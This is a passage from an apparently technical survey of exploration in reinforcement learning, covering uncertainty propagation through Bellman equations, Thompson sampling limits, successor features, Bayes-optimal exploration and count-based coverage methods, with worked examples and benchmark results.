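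$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

Other draws give other Q-values, and the variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ across draws is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about that value. Three steps bound this variance:

1. If the agent can't return to a state within an episode, the reward here has no effect on the values of later states. The two terms on the right are then independent, so their variances add.
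2. The sum is an average over next states and actions, and the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances.
3. Each item in the average is an uncertain probability times an uncertain later value. Its variance splits into a part from the probability, which is largest when the later value is as large as possible, and a part from the later value.

The result is an inequality. If $u$ denotes the solution when the two sides are equal, then

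$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb{E}[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)]\,u(s',a')$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(s,a)] + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)]}$$

The first line is the *uncertainty Bellman equation*, and $\nu$ is the *local uncertainty*, which depends only on what the agent knows about that one state and action. At the last step of an episode, $u$ is at least as large as the true variance. Each step backwards preserves this bound, so it holds at every step.

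Suppose an agent knows everything about a 20-row Deep Sea except what the chest holds. The local uncertainty is 0 everywhere except at the chest, where a reward of 1 or −1 has a variance of 1. For a policy that always moves right, the equation gives the right action in the first cell an uncertainty of 1 and the left action an uncertainty of 0, because one step left puts the chest out of reach. These values depend heavily on the policy. If the policy chooses at random after the first step, the right action's uncertainty is only 1/524,288.

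The proof has two stated assumptions, that the agent never revisits a state within an episode and that the average rewards lie in a known range. A designer can meet the first by treating the same cell at different time steps as different states, but the agent then needs a separate visit count for each cell at each time step. The independence used in the proof also requires that learning about one state gives the agent no information about another, which rules out most generalisation.

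The bound can be very loose. Take a 20-step problem with known rewards between −1 and 1, where each action has two possible next states and the agent has tried it 100 times at each step. $Q_{\max}$ is 20, so the local uncertainty can be as large as $400 \times 2/100 = 8$ per step, or 160 over the episode. That is a standard deviation of 12.6 for a return that cannot exceed 20. If the two next states have the same value, uncertainty about which one follows does not affect the action's value, but the formula still includes it in full. In practice, designers therefore tune the size of $\nu$, as Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka note in *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019). *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gave a different local term that makes the solution equal the posterior variance instead of only bounding it.

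### Why variances add and standard deviations do not

The exploration bonus $\beta/\sqrt n$ also propagates to earlier states when an agent adds it to the reward, but it is proportional to a standard deviation. O'Donoghue and colleagues show the difference with a choice between two actions. One gives a single random reward with variance $\sigma^2$ and ends the episode. The other leads into a chain of $H$ states, each with a random reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$, so the total also has variance $\sigma^2$. After trying each action $n$ times, the agent is equally uncertain about the two totals, with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ for each.

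The uncertainty Bellman equation gives the right answer for the chain, because it adds $H$ variances of $\sigma^2/(Hn)$. An agent that adds a bonus at each state adds $H$ standard deviations instead:

$$H \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

The bonus for the chain is too large by a factor of $\sqrt H$. With $\sigma = 1$, $H = 10$ and $n = 100$, the bonus is 0.316, while the true standard deviation is 0.1. The agent would have to try the chain 1,000 times before the bonus fell to 0.1.

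Adding standard deviations would be correct if all the errors along the chain were perfectly correlated, for example if every state gave the same unknown reward. Independent errors partly cancel, and the bonus does not account for this.

In an experiment with $H = 10$, the single reward averaged 1 and the chain averaged 0. Over 500 runs, an agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation quickly settled on the better action, while an agent with a tuned bonus took much longer and lost more reward. The agents also chose actions differently. The first used Thompson sampling and the second used optimism with a slowly growing multiplier, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the $\sqrt H$.

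### The Atari agent of 2018

For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a DQN a second output that learns $u$ by temporal-difference learning, just as the first output learns Q-values. The local uncertainty came from the elliptical formula on the network's last layer. The later uncertainty was multiplied by $\gamma^2$, because scaling a quantity by $\gamma$ scales its variance by $\gamma^2$. At every step the agent took the action with the highest

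$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\zeta_a \sqrt{u(s,a)}$$

where $\zeta_a$ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve for each action.

O'Donoghue and colleagues admit that this is a heuristic, because Atari games let the agent revisit states, the policy keeps changing, and the network only approximates the solution. They still report better results than DQN on 51 of 57 games. Their score table gives the same count if the better of their two versions is used for each game, while the version that passes uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time wins 49, ties 2 and loses 6. That version had a median score of 126 percent of human level, against 95 percent for the version that passes uncertainty back one step at a time and 79 percent for DQN. An agent that added the square root of the same local uncertainty to its rewards reached only 77 percent, so the novelty measure alone does not explain the gain.

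### When the agent samples each value separately

In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) argue that passing variance backwards is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploration by Thompson sampling. Their test problem is the corridor in which a wrong step ends the episode, now with $L$ steps and a forward action that varies at random between cells.

Before the agent finds the reward, its average estimates for the two actions in a cell are equal. Suppose the forward action has a standard deviation of 1, because it leads towards the unknown end, and the other action has one of 0.1. If the agent draws a value for each action from a bell curve and takes the action with the higher value, it goes forward with probability one half, because the difference between the draws is as likely to be positive as negative. The probability would be the same if both standard deviations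 were 0.1.

The general proof uses the same symmetry. For any action in a cell, the event that its draw beats all the others has a mirror image, in which its draw loses to all the others. The two events are equally likely and can't both happen, so each has a probability of at most one half. If the draws in different cells are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the agent completes any particular sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most

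$$2^{-L}$$

For 20 steps, the chance is again about one in a million. The 2018 Atari agent draws fresh noise for every action at every step, so the result applies to it no matter how accurate its variances are. In the experiment, it learned no faster than an agent that chose actions at random.

Passing variance backwards is also unnecessary, because Thompson sampling uses a draw only to find which action ranks highest in each state. Multiplying every value in every draw by 10 makes the variances 100 times too large but changes none of the choices.

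The values an agent draws for different states need to be consistent with one another. An agent that samples a model of the whole environment gets this automatically. If the sampled model has a reward at the end of the corridor, going forward looks good in every cell. Bootstrapped ensembles also give consistent values when the agent follows one member for an entire episode.

Optimistic starting values would break the symmetry, because an untried action would keep a higher average than a tried one. Janz and colleagues reply that this effect can disappear quickly with neural networks, since training on visited states also lowers the estimates for unvisited ones.

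### Successor features

Their remedy, also called Successor Uncertainties, makes all the Q-values depend on a single random draw. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s,a)^\top w$. *Successor features* are a learned prediction of the features the agent will meet in future under its current policy, with nearer ones weighted more:

$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_t + \gamma\phi_{t+1} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+2} + \dots\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$$

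The agent learns $\psi$ by temporal-difference learning, with features in place of rewards. It also runs a Bayesian regression of the rewards on the features, which gives a posterior over $w$. One draw of $w$ then determines the value of every action in every state.

In the 20-step corridor, with a separate feature for each action in each cell, suppose the agent already knows that every action except the last forward step gives a reward of 0. Only that step's weight, $w_{\text{end}}$, is uncertain. The value of going forward in any cell is a positive multiple of $w_{\text{end}}$, since the current policy has some chance of reaching the end from there, and the value of the other action is 0. The agent therefore goes forward in all 20 cells whenever the draw of $w_{\text{end}}$ is positive, which happens in half of the episodes rather than one in a million.

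Real agents do worse than this because their estimates of the other rewards are also noisy and the multiple shrinks with distance from the end. Janz and colleagues prove a weaker result, assuming that the agent has explored at random so far. They show that once the agent has visited a cell often enough, its probability of moving forward from there, given that it moved forward at every earlier cell, is almost certainly above one half.

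Successor Uncertainties and bootstrapped DQN with random priors both succeeded on long corridors, but bootstrapped DQN, which trains an ensemble, needed about 25 times as much computation. In a harder chain problem, learning time grew with the length of the chain raised to the power 2.5 for Successor Uncertainties and 3 for the ensemble. Doubling the length therefore multiplied learning time by 5.7 for Successor Uncertainties and by 8 for the ensemble.

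Many earlier tests could not have revealed the problem, because the same action led forward in every cell. Janz and colleagues prove that a last-layer Bayesian method with a single positive feature solves such a corridor of any length in a median of one episode. The method samples a preference for one action and applies it in every cell.

They also tested the method on 49 Atari games, where 1 means human level:

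| Agent | Median score | Games above human level | Points in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 38 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped DQN, without priors | 1.60 | 33 | 100 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 25 | 499 |
| DQN | 1.00 | 24 | 0 |

The Successor Uncertainties method beat bootstrapped DQN on 36 games and the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43. But it scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which shows that a high median score is weak evidence of performance on the hardest exploration problems. The method may underestimate its uncertainty because it treats the learned transitions as exact and applies Bayesian inference only to rewards.

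### Tree search with propagated uncertainty

The $2^{-L}$ result concerns agents that choose actions using random draws, which an optimistic agent does not use. In the cell where the two actions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an agent that adds the standard deviation to the estimate goes forward every time. Janz and colleagues themselves call propagated uncertainty desirable for this kind of agent. Imagawa and colleagues built an optimistic agent that adds the square root of the propagated variance to the value of a whole policy. It learned faster than random network distillation in a small grid world, but on Atari they report only a modest gain in learning speed on one game, *Frostbite*.

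*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) applies optimism to agents that plan ahead. AlphaZero and MuZero, programs that mastered board games, choose each move by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The agent simulates many sequences of actions from the current state and stores them as a tree. Each simulation follows promising or rarely tried branches to a new state, and a neural network estimates that state's value. The agent then uses the estimate to update the average value of every action along the path.

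The network's estimate may be a guess, and ordinary tree search treats it the same as a well-founded one. This applies even to AlphaZero, which has the exact rules of the game, because its value network has still trained on limited experience. Oren and colleagues therefore pass a variance back alongside the value:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_k] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat R(s_k,a_k)] + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[G_{k+1}]$$

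$G_k$ is the simulated return from step $k$ of the path. A network trained with the uncertainty Bellman equation estimates the variance at the new state. The network can also use the largest later uncertainty instead of the policy's average, which bounds the uncertainty of every policy and avoids the dilution seen in Deep Sea.

An action in the tree usually lies on several simulated paths. All of them use the same networks, so their errors may well be correlated, and the agent averages the standard deviations instead of assuming that errors cancel. If two paths have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1, the action gets 0.3, whereas independent errors would give about 0.25. The search then favors actions for which the average return plus $\beta$ times this standard deviation is high.

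Oren and colleagues tested the method on writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The agent received a reward only for a correct program, and there were about a trillion possible states. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution is 6 symbols long, one of about 16 million sequences of that length. AlphaZero with the new search found a correct program with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. It was faster still when novelty counts were based only on the program's input and output, so part of the gain depends on what is counted.

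On Deep Sea, ordinary AlphaZero solved only the smallest grid, and only once, when its initial random data happened to include the goal. A comparison agent used the same kind of uncertainty estimates to choose actions but did not pass uncertainty through the search tree. It was much slower than the full method, and its MuZero version solved the 40-row grid in only two of five runs and the 50-row grid in none. Passing uncertainty through the tree therefore helped more than using the estimates only to choose actions.

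### Value bonuses from ensemble errors

The value bonuses of Wahab and colleagues, published in February 2026, send uncertainty backwards without computing a variance. The bonus is the agent's largest error in learning a set of random value functions. Each function $f$ is a fixed network, and it is correct for an imaginary task with the rewards

$$r_f = f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, every term except the first cancels, so the return is exactly $f(s,a)$. A second network $\hat f$ learns the imaginary task by temporal-difference learning. Because the agent has $f$, it can compute the error of $\hat f$ at any time.

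Suppose $f$ is 0.7 for the current action and 0.5 for the next one, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the reward is $0.7 - 0.45 = 0.25$. If $\hat f$ wrongly gives 0.1 for the next action, its training target for the current one is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$. Even if it learns this target perfectly, its error for the current action is 0.36, which is 0.9 times its error of 0.4 for the next action. The error for the current action can only disappear once the error for the next one has. If $\hat f$ had learned to copy $f$ directly, as in random network distillation, its error for the current action would fall to 0 regardless of its error for the next one.

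The errors keep their signs as they propagate, so independent errors along a path partly cancel, and the method does not inflate the uncertainty estimate for a long chain by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The agent keeps several such pairs of networks but updates only one pair per step, so it needs roughly twice the computation of the underlying algorithm.

Wahab and colleagues measured exploration on Deep Sea with all rewards removed. On a grid with 50 rows, their agent visited all 1,275 reachable cells within 10,000 episodes, even with a single pair of networks. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors covered the grids with 30 and 35 rows but not the larger ones, and two methods that add bonuses to the reward soon stopped finding new cells. A version of their agent that copied $f$ directly fell in between, which supports the explanation that uncertainty about later states has to propagate back to earlier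 ones.

The results on Atari were mixed. Over three runs on each of six games, the method did better than bootstrapped DQN. Random network distillation was slightly ahead of it on *Pitfall*, another bonus method overtook it on *Gravitar*, and no agent did well on *Private Eye*. The bonuses shrank to zero in every experiment, but Wahab and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this when the agent's policy keeps changing.

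### What the agent will learn on the way

All these methods estimate the agent's current uncertainty about later values. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that this is the wrong quantity to use, because the agent's uncertainty will change as it acts, and a good plan takes that change into account. A *Bayes-optimal* policy does so by choosing each action based on everything the agent has seen so far. It maximises the expected return over all the worlds the agent considers possible, including the benefit of what the agent will learn later.

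Fellows and colleagues use the tiger problem from 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen before opening one. Suppose the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, −1 for listening, which reveals where the tiger is, and 0 for waiting. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is to listen and then open the safe door, for a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$.

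An agent using Thompson sampling never listens, because it knows where the tiger is in the world it samples and opens the other door at once. It is wrong half the time, so its average return is −45. An agent that averages the Q-values of the two possible worlds also never listens. In both worlds, waiting one step and then opening the safe door is worth 9, while listening first is worth 8, so the agent waits forever. It calculates these averages as if the uncertainty would disappear after the next action, whatever that action is.

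Fellows and colleagues prove that policies built by mixing the best policies for particular worlds, as bootstrapped DQN with random priors does, can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal. According to them, other *model-free* methods, which estimate values without modelling the world's transitions, plan as if the agent's beliefs would never change. Satisfying the uncertainty Bellman equation does not prevent this problem, because even an exact variance does not indicate that an information-gathering action such as listening would change the agent's next choice.

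The objection also applies to Successor Uncertainties, which succeeds if it matches an agent that samples whole worlds. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* concedes that such exploration is not generally Bayes-optimal but defends it as a practical compromise, because the computation needed for the Bayes-optimal policy grows exponentially with problem size.

*Bayesian Exploration Networks* instead uses a recurrent network to compute a Q-value, $Q(h,a)$, that depends on the agent's whole history. The value of listening then includes what the agent will do after hearing the answer. Two further networks model the randomness of the training target and the posterior over its distribution. The target is a single number, which keeps the problem manageable. Modeling the whole next state would need far more data, since estimating a bell curve to a fixed accuracy takes 19 samples in two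 dimensions and 842,000 in ten.

The test was a search-and-rescue task on a 7-by-7 grid with four victims and eight hazards, where the agent can listen for both. When the agents started with no knowledge of the task, bootstrapped DQN with priors did better than a standard recurrent agent but never learned to listen, while the new method learned to. In another test, the new agent trained in related simulations and then, in a single episode on an unfamiliar grid, rescued all four victims and avoided every hazard. A version whose Q-values ignored the history kept running into hazards.

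The agent is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal only if its networks finish training after every observation, although a few training steps per observation were enough in these tests. Bayes-optimality also depends on the prior, so an agent that starts out confident about the wrong door has no reason to listen.

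## Can an agent predict whether its knowledge will cover the states ahead?

The members of an ensemble trained only on rewards of 0 may all estimate that a route is worth 0, even if it passes through states on which none of them has data. The spread of their value estimates is measured in units of reward, and it need not reflect whether the agent's experience covers the states that a plan leads to. An agent can check this coverage directly, without any information about reward, by predicting which states a policy will lead to and comparing them with the states it has visited.

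### The probability of leaving known territory

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, built such a check into an algorithm called E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Like R-max, E3 treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes accurately. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least, so some state soon becomes known. If there are six states and each becomes known after 400 visits, at least one must be known after $6 \times 399 + 1 = 2{,}395$ such steps.

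In a known state, the agent plans with a model that contains the known states and one extra state, which stands for everything else. Transitions between known states keep their estimated probabilities. Every other transition leads to the extra state, which the agent can never leave. The *escape probability* of a policy is the probability that it ends in the extra state within $T$ steps. The highest escape probability available from a state $s$ with $k$ steps to go follows from a calculation that works backwards from $e_0 = 0$:

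$$e_k(s) = \max_a \Big[\sum_{s' \notin K} \hat P(s'\mid s,a) + \sum_{s' \in K} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\, e_{k-1}(s')\Big]$$

where $K$ is the set of known states. The agent needs no information about the world outside $K$, because the calculation stops at the first exit.

A small chance of leaving the known states at each step adds up quickly. If a policy has a 10 percent chance of leaving at each step, its chance of staying for ten steps is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, so its escape probability is about 65 percent.

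Whether an agent's knowledge will cover the states ahead depends on its policy as well as its experience. Suppose an agent knows only the three lowest cells of a river, an upstream stroke succeeds with probability 0.35, and a failed stroke leaves the agent where it is. If it keeps swimming upstream from the lowest cell, it has a 74 percent chance of leaving the known cells within ten steps, since it needs at least three successful strokes. If it keeps swimming downstream, the chance is 0.

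The central result of the paper is the "Explore or Exploit" lemma. Take any set of known states, any starting state in the set, any number of steps $T$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the model has the true probabilities for the known states, at least one of these statements holds:

- Some policy in the model has a $T$-step return within $\alpha$ of the best possible $T$-step return in the real world.
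- Some policy in the model has an escape probability greater than $\alpha/G$, where $G$ is the largest possible $T$-step return.

To prove it, Kearns and Singh take the best policy in the real world and divide its paths into those that stay among the known states and those that leave. If the policy's return in the model falls short of its real return by more than $\alpha$, the paths that leave must contribute more than $\alpha$ to the real return. No path is worth more than $G$, so the policy must leave with a probability greater than $\alpha/G$. If the return is the average reward per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $G = 1$, and a shortfall of 0.1 implies an escape probability above 10 percent.

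The lemma gives the agent a rule for choosing between exploring and exploiting. For a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, the agent computes the highest escape probability from its current state. If this exceeds $\varepsilon/(2G)$, it follows the escaping policy for $T$ steps. Otherwise the best policy inside the known set must be close to optimal, and the agent follows it. The agent doesn't have to know in advance how much reward is available. However, it visits every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything, so Kearns and Singh suggest a more practical variant that explores with a probability that shrinks over time.

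They also admit that their bounds are too large for practical use. The required number of tries per action grows with $(NTG/\varepsilon)^4$ for $N$ states and $T$ steps. With 6 states, 10 steps, $G = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that term is $600^4$, or about 130 billion. The method also works only if the agent can recognise a state when it returns to it.

### Predicted visits as counts

Successor features predict the features an agent will encounter. If each state is its own feature, they become the *successor representation*, a table in which the entry $\Psi(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$, starting from $s$. An agent could compare this forecast with its record of past visits. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, instead add up the entries for each starting state, ignoring which states they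 refer to.

The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so a correct forecast always sums to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for $\gamma = 0.95$. Temporal-difference learning starts from a table of zeros and approaches this number from below, so a small sum indicates little experience. For a state that always leads back to itself, with a learning rate of 0.1, the sum is 0.98 after 10 visits, 7.9 after 100 and 19.9 after 1,000. The agent's bonus is a multiple of one over the sum, so it levels off at the same value everywhere. The sum can therefore stand in for a visit count only until the forecast becomes accurate.

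To analyse this, Machado and colleagues define a simpler version that adds one imaginary transition out of every state, leading nowhere. As in the Garden of Eden model, the agent takes this transition with probability $1/(n+1)$ from a state it has visited $n$ times. The sum is then the expected discounted number of steps before the agent takes an imaginary transition, so it is a graded version of E3's escape probability. If the agent has visited every state nine times, it takes an imaginary transition with probability 0.1 per step and the sum is 6.9. If it has visited every state 99 times, the sum is 16.8.

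The sum also depends on the states ahead. A state with 999 visits that leads only to unvisited states has a sum of 1.95, far below 20. This is why the paper's theorem, which relates the sum to the state's own visit count, is so loose. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 visits, it allows any sum from 1.94 to 19.99.

Machado and colleagues tested both versions on RiverSwim and SixArms for 5,000 steps. The table gives the total reward in millions. *Sarsa* is similar to Q-learning but learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

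| Method | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, epsilon-greedy | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sarsa with the successor bonus | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| E3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| R-max | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Model with imaginary transitions | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Interval estimation | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The bonus clearly helps in RiverSwim. The SixArms result is inconclusive because its confidence interval extends 2.3 million either side of the average. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated the test with a representation that also encodes the rewards along the way. This representation raised the RiverSwim total to 2.96 million, but the SixArms interval was even wider.

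For Atari games, a neural network learned successor features of its own internal features. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent averaged 1,395 points after 100 million frames, compared with 0 for the same network without the additions and 525 for random network distillation. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-counts scored higher, at 2,942. The agent also needed a side task, predicting the next screen, to learn useful features. Without it, the average fell to 100.

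### Adding past visits to future ones

Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, do use the forecast to predict which states the agent will visit. Their agent records the share $\eta$ of the trajectory it has already spent in each state. For each possible action $a$, it also predicts the share $\psi(a)$ it will spend in each state during the rest of the trajectory. The sum $\eta + \psi(a)$ is a forecast of the entire trajectory, and the agent takes the action whose forecast has the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread.

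Suppose a trajectory lasts four steps in a space of four cells, and the agent has visited cells 1 and 2. If one action leads to cells 3 and 4, the agent predicts that it will spend a quarter of the trajectory in each cell, and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. If another action leads back to cell 2 and then to cell 3, the predicted shares for cells 1 to 4 are 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the entropy is 1.5 bits.

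Looking ahead can change which new cell is the better choice. For example, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid starts in the top left corner and moves right twice and down once. The cells to its left and right are both new, so a bonus for the next cell's novelty would be equal for both moves. However, going left allows the agent to visit all 16 cells without repeating one, in 15 moves from the start. Going right turns the top right corner into a dead end, so the agent will have to revisit some cell to cover the whole grid.

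The agent's later choices depend on its whole history, so the forecast must too, and Jain and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network. They compared their agent with MaxEnt, which also seeks an even spread of visits across states but chooses actions from the current state alone. MaxEnt can't take account of which places it has already searched, so it has to randomise. In two multi-room mazes, MaxEnt found 50 to 60 percent of the cells in one trajectory, while the new agent found all of them. With two simulated robot arms, the new agent covered about 90 percent of the space, while MaxEnt covered roughly 50 and 40 percent.

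The agent learned its forecasts by repeating each task many times, sometimes for up to 500 episodes, but the record $\eta$ covers only the current trajectory. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to search a place efficiently after practising there, but not that it can recognise in advance that a route leads beyond its past experience.

### Looking up predicted frames

An agent that plays from images can forecast the images themselves. Yin, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the next frame of a game from recent frames and an action. A second network compresses each frame for hashing, and the agent counts the codes of the frames it has actually seen. When it explores, it predicts three frames ahead for every action, looks up the count $n_i$ of each predicted frame's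 code, and scores the action as

$$\rho(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\beta^{\,i-1}}{\sqrt{n_i + 0.01}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action that leads to three frames that each have a count of 100 scores 0.3, and one that leads to frames with counts of 100, 25 and 4 scores 0.8. When exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest score. Otherwise, it follows its value estimates, which the counts don't directly affect.

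The comparison only works if a predicted frame gets the same code as the real frame it stands for. At first, the two codes differed by more than one binary digit on average in every game, even though the predicted pictures looked almost perfect. A code that the agent has never seen can raise the score by as much as 10, a hundred times as much as a frame it has seen 100 times, so a small flaw in a prediction would make the frame seem highly novel. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the compressing network a second time to give matching frames similar features, which greatly reduced the mismatch.

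With this method, a DQN scored higher than one with random exploration on all five games tested, including *Frostbite* (1,812 against 328) and *Breakout* (452 against 401). But the frame predictor had learned from 500,000 transitions from a fully trained agent. An agent that is new to a game has no such data, and its predictions would be least reliable in the unfamiliar parts of the game, where it needs them most.

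### Random questions about the longer future

Predicting entire images several steps ahead is difficult, and errors compound. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues proposed predicting summary numbers instead. A *general value function* predicts the discounted sum of any chosen signal, in place of reward, under a given policy. Their method uses 128 outputs of a fixed random network, applied to each observation, as the signals and trains predictors to learn their discounted sums under the agent's current policy.

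They illustrate the advantage with a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends in a run of blue ones. The agent sees only the tile it is standing on. Random network distillation quickly learns both colours, so its bonus fades and does not return at the end of the corridor, where the tiles are a colour it has already learned. A predictor of discounted sums learns the alternation, so its error jumps when the pattern breaks.

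The sum of future signals depends on chance, so the prediction error would remain high in a noisy place. Ramesh and colleagues therefore train at least two predictors and calculate the bonus by multiplying their average squared error by the variance between their predictions. If a signal is 0 or 1 at random and both predictors have settled on 0.5, the error is 0.25 but the variance is 0, so there is no bonus. If they predict 0.4 and 0.6 and the outcome is 1, the average error is 0.26, the variance is 0.02, and the bonus is about 0.005. The agent can calculate this bonus without keeping a list of places it has been.

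The hardest test was a "diabolical lock" with 100 columns and ten actions in each state, only one of which is right. A wrong action sends the agent into a dead row for the rest of the episode, and each right action before the end carries a small penalty. A random agent would reach the reward with probability $10^{-100}$. After 20 million frames, the new agent had reached the last column in all ten runs, while an agent with random network distillation had reached column 46 on average and column 58 at best. Ramesh and colleagues explain that the future is easy to predict in the dead row, so the bonus disappears there, while an agent on the right path keeps encountering surprises.

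The discount factor for the signals sets how far ahead the predictors forecast. At 0, the target matches that of random network distillation. At the default of 0.6, the forecast covers about 11 steps. A factor of 0.95 worked better in one maze and worse in another, so the best horizon depends on the task. The forecasts also change whenever the policy does, so a familiar state can become "interesting" again, and the agent may explore too much.

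### Goals in uncertain regions

An agent that learns to reach any goal it is given can practise where its knowledge is weakest by choosing its own goals there. Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022), in *Query The Agent*, do this with three value networks, each with a small extra output that predicts the next state. This output uses the same internal features as the value estimate, so Alverio and colleagues argue that disagreement between the three predictions reflects how well the value networks understand the state. The agent computes this disagreement for states it has already visited, averages it over several random actions, and picks a state where the average is high as its next goal.

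A neural network can forget what it has learned, so the disagreement can rise again in a region the agent visited long ago, and the agent then returns there. A visit count would miss this because it only grows. In simulated mazes, the method solved tasks in fewer steps than MEGA, which picks rarely visited goals, although MEGA nearly caught up in the longest mazes. Disagreement between value estimates worked much worse than disagreement between predicted next states. Alverio and colleagues attribute this to value estimates having more sources of noise.

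Their agent stopped learning properly when they added small random errors, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05, to the uncertainty estimates. They conclude that the method relies on very precise estimates. The rule for choosing goals may be part of the cause, because it rescales uncertainties to between 0 and 1 and, with the published settings, excludes every candidate below about 0.944. If the errors apply to the rescaled numbers, an error of 0.05 is nearly as large as the range from which the agent picks its goals.

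All the candidates are states the agent has already seen, and the predictions cover only one step ahead. The agent can therefore aim for the edge of its experience, but the method doesn't predict what lies beyond that edge or whether the route there passes through unfamiliar states.

### Predictions about the agent's own predictions

General value functions can also forecast how reliable the agent's other predictions will be. Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, propose that an agent learn three such forecasts alongside its ordinary ones, all by temporal-difference learning:

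- *Visitation* uses a constant signal, such as 1 at every step. As in the successor representation, the learned sum starts near 0 and grows with experience.
- *Error* uses the temporal-difference error of another prediction as its signal.
- *Variance* comes from the difference between two general value functions and describes how widely the outcomes scatter.

They illustrate the idea with a robot in a 3-by-3 grid. The robot predicts the colour of the wall in each direction and sees a wall's colour only when it moves into that wall. The colour of the upper wall keeps changing, while the others change little or not at all. The robot moves at random but favours up and left, so it spends much of its time in the upper left corner.

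The robot has bumped into both the left and the upper wall many times, but the forecast of squared error shows that it can trust its prediction for the left wall, while its prediction for the upper one remains poor. A visit count alone would suggest that its knowledge is good at both walls. High error despite many visits suggests aleatoric uncertainty, while a low visit count suggests that more experience might help. An agent that monitored only one of these measures could not distinguish the two cases.

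These forecasts are value functions, so they can cover the steps ahead as well as the present one. Sherstan and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek out low confidence in a safe environment and avoid it in a dangerous one. Their position paper uses the grid to illustrate the proposal and does not test whether an agent makes better decisions with such forecasts.

### States the agent did not know existed

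All these methods assume that the agent can somehow represent the states it might reach. An estimated model assigns zero probability to any outcome that has never occurred, including a transition to a previously unknown state. The agent can still put an upper bound on the probability of such a surprise. If it has taken an action $m$ times without one, the probability of a surprise on the next try is below about $3/m$ with 95 percent confidence. After 185 tries, this bound is about 1.6 percent.

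Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, address what an agent should do when it reaches a state it didn't know about. Their agent starts with a list of some of the states and adds each new one when it lands there. Its table of value estimates has no entry for a new state, so the agent adds one, set to the average of the entries for the states already on the list. It then continues with an optimistic form of Q-learning.

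For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ episodes and $H$ steps per episode, they prove that the total shortfall in reward is, with high probability, at most

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^4SA + H^2S\sqrt{T}\big)$$

The first two terms are the same as for the underlying algorithm when it knows every state from the start, and the third is the added loss from discovering them. Since all the terms grow more slowly than $T$, the average loss per episode tends to zero. For 100 states and 10 steps per episode, though, the third term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has completed about a million episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

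The proof requires the initial values to be optimistic, and the average is optimistic only if unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state. Zhu and colleagues call this the "homeland condition". Many problems that require exploration don't meet it. In the three-cell corridor, an agent that knows only cells 1 and 2, whose values are 0.81 and 0.9, would initialize the value of cell 3 to about 0.86, which is below its true value of 1.

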